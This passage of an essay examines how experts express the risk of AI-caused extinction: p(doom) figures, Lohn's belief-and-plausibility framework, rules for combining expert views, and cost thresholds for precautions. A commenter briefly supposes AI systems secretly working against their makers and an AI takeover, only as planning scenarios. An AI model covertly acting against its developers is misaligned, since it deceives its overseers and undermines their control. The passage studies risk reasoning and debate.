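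Yudkowsky suggests asking people for the minimum policy they think is both necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction, instead of a probability. Their answers would reveal more about their reasoning, since someone who says "better testing" sees the problem very differently from someone who says "a worldwide ban". But commenters pointed out that he doesn't specify whose policy he means, and that several different policies might work. One asked whether a sufficient policy would have to cut the risk to 50%, 10%, 1% or zero, which reintroduces the numbers Yudkowsky wanted to avoid.

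The same commenter argued that people working to prevent an AI takeover need at least a rough probability of one to plan. They said they constantly think about how the risk would change if AI systems secretly worked against their makers, or if the leading company acted responsibly and had a three-year lead.

Suppose one project would lower the risk of takeover from 20% to 15% if AI companies were careful, and another would lower it from 60% to 50% if they raced. If there is an 80% chance that companies will be careful, the first project lowers the overall risk by 4 percentage points (0.8 × 5) and the second by 2 (0.2 × 10). If the chance is 50%, the reductions are 2.5 and 5 points, so the second project is better. To choose between them, a planner needs the risk under each condition and the probability of each, even if the figures are rough.

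Yudkowsky might accept much of this, because he also asks for estimates that depend on people's actions. He mainly objects to compressing everything into one figure and then treating it as the most important thing to know about a person. The planner in the example couldn't use an overall p(doom) to decide which project to choose.

### Lohn's alternative to a single probability

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology tries to separate what experts know from what they don't. He asks readers to imagine a six-sided die of which they have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank.

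Only one side definitely has a star, so the evidence supports a star with a strength of 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Two sides definitely lack one, so as many as four could have stars, and he calls 4/6 the Plausibility of a star. The gap between the two is due to ignorance about the three unseen sides. Someone who assumed the unseen sides were like the seen ones would put the probability of a star at 1/3.

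Lohn applies this to AI by dividing an expert's view into three parts that add up to 1. *C* is the strength of the evidence that catastrophe will happen, *N* is the strength of the evidence that it won't, and *I* is ignorance. Then

Belief = *C*, Plausibility = *C* + *I*, and probability = *C* / (*C* + *N*).

Two experts can therefore give the same probability for very different reasons.

| Case | Evidence for (*C*) | Evidence against (*N*) | Ignorance (*I*) | Plausibility | Probability |
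|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A star on the die | 16.7% | 33.3% | 50% | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Expert who says "25%" and claims to know everything relevant | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| Expert who says "25%" and knows almost nothing | 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 25% |

The last two experts would have identical entries in a list of p(doom) values, but the first thinks the evidence mostly points to safety, and the second thinks there is hardly any evidence. More research would probably be much more useful to the second.

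Lohn also shows that people can disagree widely about the probability of catastrophe while agreeing about the evidence for it. In one study, sceptics put the risk at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. Both groups could have the same Belief of 0.05%, if the sceptics thought they had strong evidence against catastrophe and the concerned group thought they had almost none. Nobody asked the groups the questions needed to check this. Lohn thinks the concerned group probably did have a higher Belief, because its members were impressed by cases of more intelligent species wiping out less intelligent ones.

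The results become harder to interpret when Lohn combines experts' views. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe and assign the rest to ignorance. Their combined Belief is 32%, or 1 − 0.85 × 0.80. Neither expert has evidence against catastrophe, so each strengthens the other's case.

If the rest of each expert's view is instead evidence against catastrophe, the experts' agreement has a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 for catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 for safety. The remaining 0.29 is conflict between the experts. Yager's rule treats this conflict as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so both figures become 0.03 / 0.71, or about 4.2%.

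The same two statements can produce a Belief of 3%, 4.2% or 32%, depending on what the experts meant and which rule the analyst prefers. Lohn acknowledges that such large differences between methods are an important shortcoming. The rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence, which is doubtful for people who have read the same books about AI. For experts who have reviewed the same evidence, Lohn recommends a different method that gives a result close to an average.

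His formula for probability can also mislead. An expert with weak evidence for catastrophe and none against it would get a probability of 100%, because *C* / (*C* + *N*) equals 1 whenever *N* is zero. Splitting ignorance evenly between the two outcomes would avoid this, but it would raise the chance of a star on the die from 33% to 42%. So even for a die, the probability depends partly on an assumption about what nobody has seen.

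Policymakers can follow Lohn's practical advice without any of this mathematics. He wants them to keep asking for a probability, and also to ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. These questions would have been useful in September 2026, because Coxon's "could" is close to a claim of Plausibility, and Hubinger's "over 10%" might have rested on strong evidence or very little.

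Putting numbers on the answers to Lohn's questions wouldn't satisfy Narayanan and Kapoor, because the experts would still be guessing. Lohn accepts that he is trying "to quantify the unknowable", but thinks the approach would help people explain what they mean. It could also lead people to overstate the threat. Lohn expects that ignorance about AI may produce "alarmingly large" Plausibility figures, and a newspaper could easily report a 99.7% Plausibility of extinction as a 99.7% chance.

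### Whether both arguments can be right

Someone can consistently think that "could" gives a government too little information and that "10%" implies more knowledge than anyone has. A warning may need a likelihood that its author can't reliably estimate. Critics of vague warnings and critics of numbers contradict each other only when they disagree about whether a warning should include a probability.

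However, threat inflation is hard to prove if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can produce a reliable analysis of the risk of extinction from AI. Critics need a disinterested analysis to compare a warning with. Without one, they could still show that the warning lacks adequate support, but not how far it exceeds the true risk. Narayanan and Kapoor face the same difficulty when they suggest that the estimates are too high. One reader replied that the uncertainty applies to their own claims too, and asked how they could be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary and would probably increase the danger.

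Decisions often don't require a precise probability. Marcus quotes Aryeh Englander, a doctoral student working on these estimates, who recommends first working out which probabilities would change the decision. If a government would choose the same policy at 10% and at 90%, it has no reason to argue about where in that range the risk lies.

How high the probability has to be depends on the cost of the precaution. Suppose that a precaution would remove a fraction *r* of the risk, that it costs as much as saving *L* lives by other means, and that eight billion people are alive. If we count only those people, the precaution is worthwhile when the probability of extinction is above

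*L* / (*r* × 8 billion).

A small research programme that removes a tenth of the risk but uses resources that could otherwise save 8,000 lives would be worthwhile if the risk were above 1 in 100,000. A long halt that removes half the risk but delays medicines that would have saved 40 million people would be worthwhile only if the risk were above 1%. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% and the AI experts' median of 3% are both high enough to justify the research programme. Only the experts' median is high enough to justify the halt, so the dispute between the two groups could decide whether a halt is worthwhile.

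These thresholds also help explain the appeal of possibilistic arguments. If we count everyone who might ever be born, the threshold falls almost to zero, and a bare possibility seems to justify any precaution. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs any finite sacrifice. They recommend policies that would do more good than harm even if the risk from AI were negligible, so choosing them doesn't require an estimate of that risk. The reader who questioned their confidence thought such policies should also be good enough if the risk turned out to be high.

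Even an accurate probability of extinction would leave out how it might happen. Harford describes a large computer company whose planners forecast total demand for computing power. Their numbers might have been accurate, but they hadn't seriously considered whether people would want that power in mainframes, which the company sold, or in laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a government that knew the risk of extinction was exactly 10% still wouldn't know whether to fear a deliberate attack, an accident or a gradual loss of control.

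A person can reasonably take some steps without estimating the risk, as Gowers has. He avoided the subject for some time, partly because he feared where it might lead. He wondered how he could face his young grandson if he came to believe that AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone within five years and didn't make a big effort to prevent it. He is still too uncertain to argue for a particular position, and hopes only that people who dismiss the danger will learn the standard replies to their objections. He didn't need a probability to hope for that or to join the advisory panel of a safety institute. Halting AI development for years is a much bigger request, so anyone who asks governments to do it has to convince them that the risk is above a much higher threshold, with or without a number.
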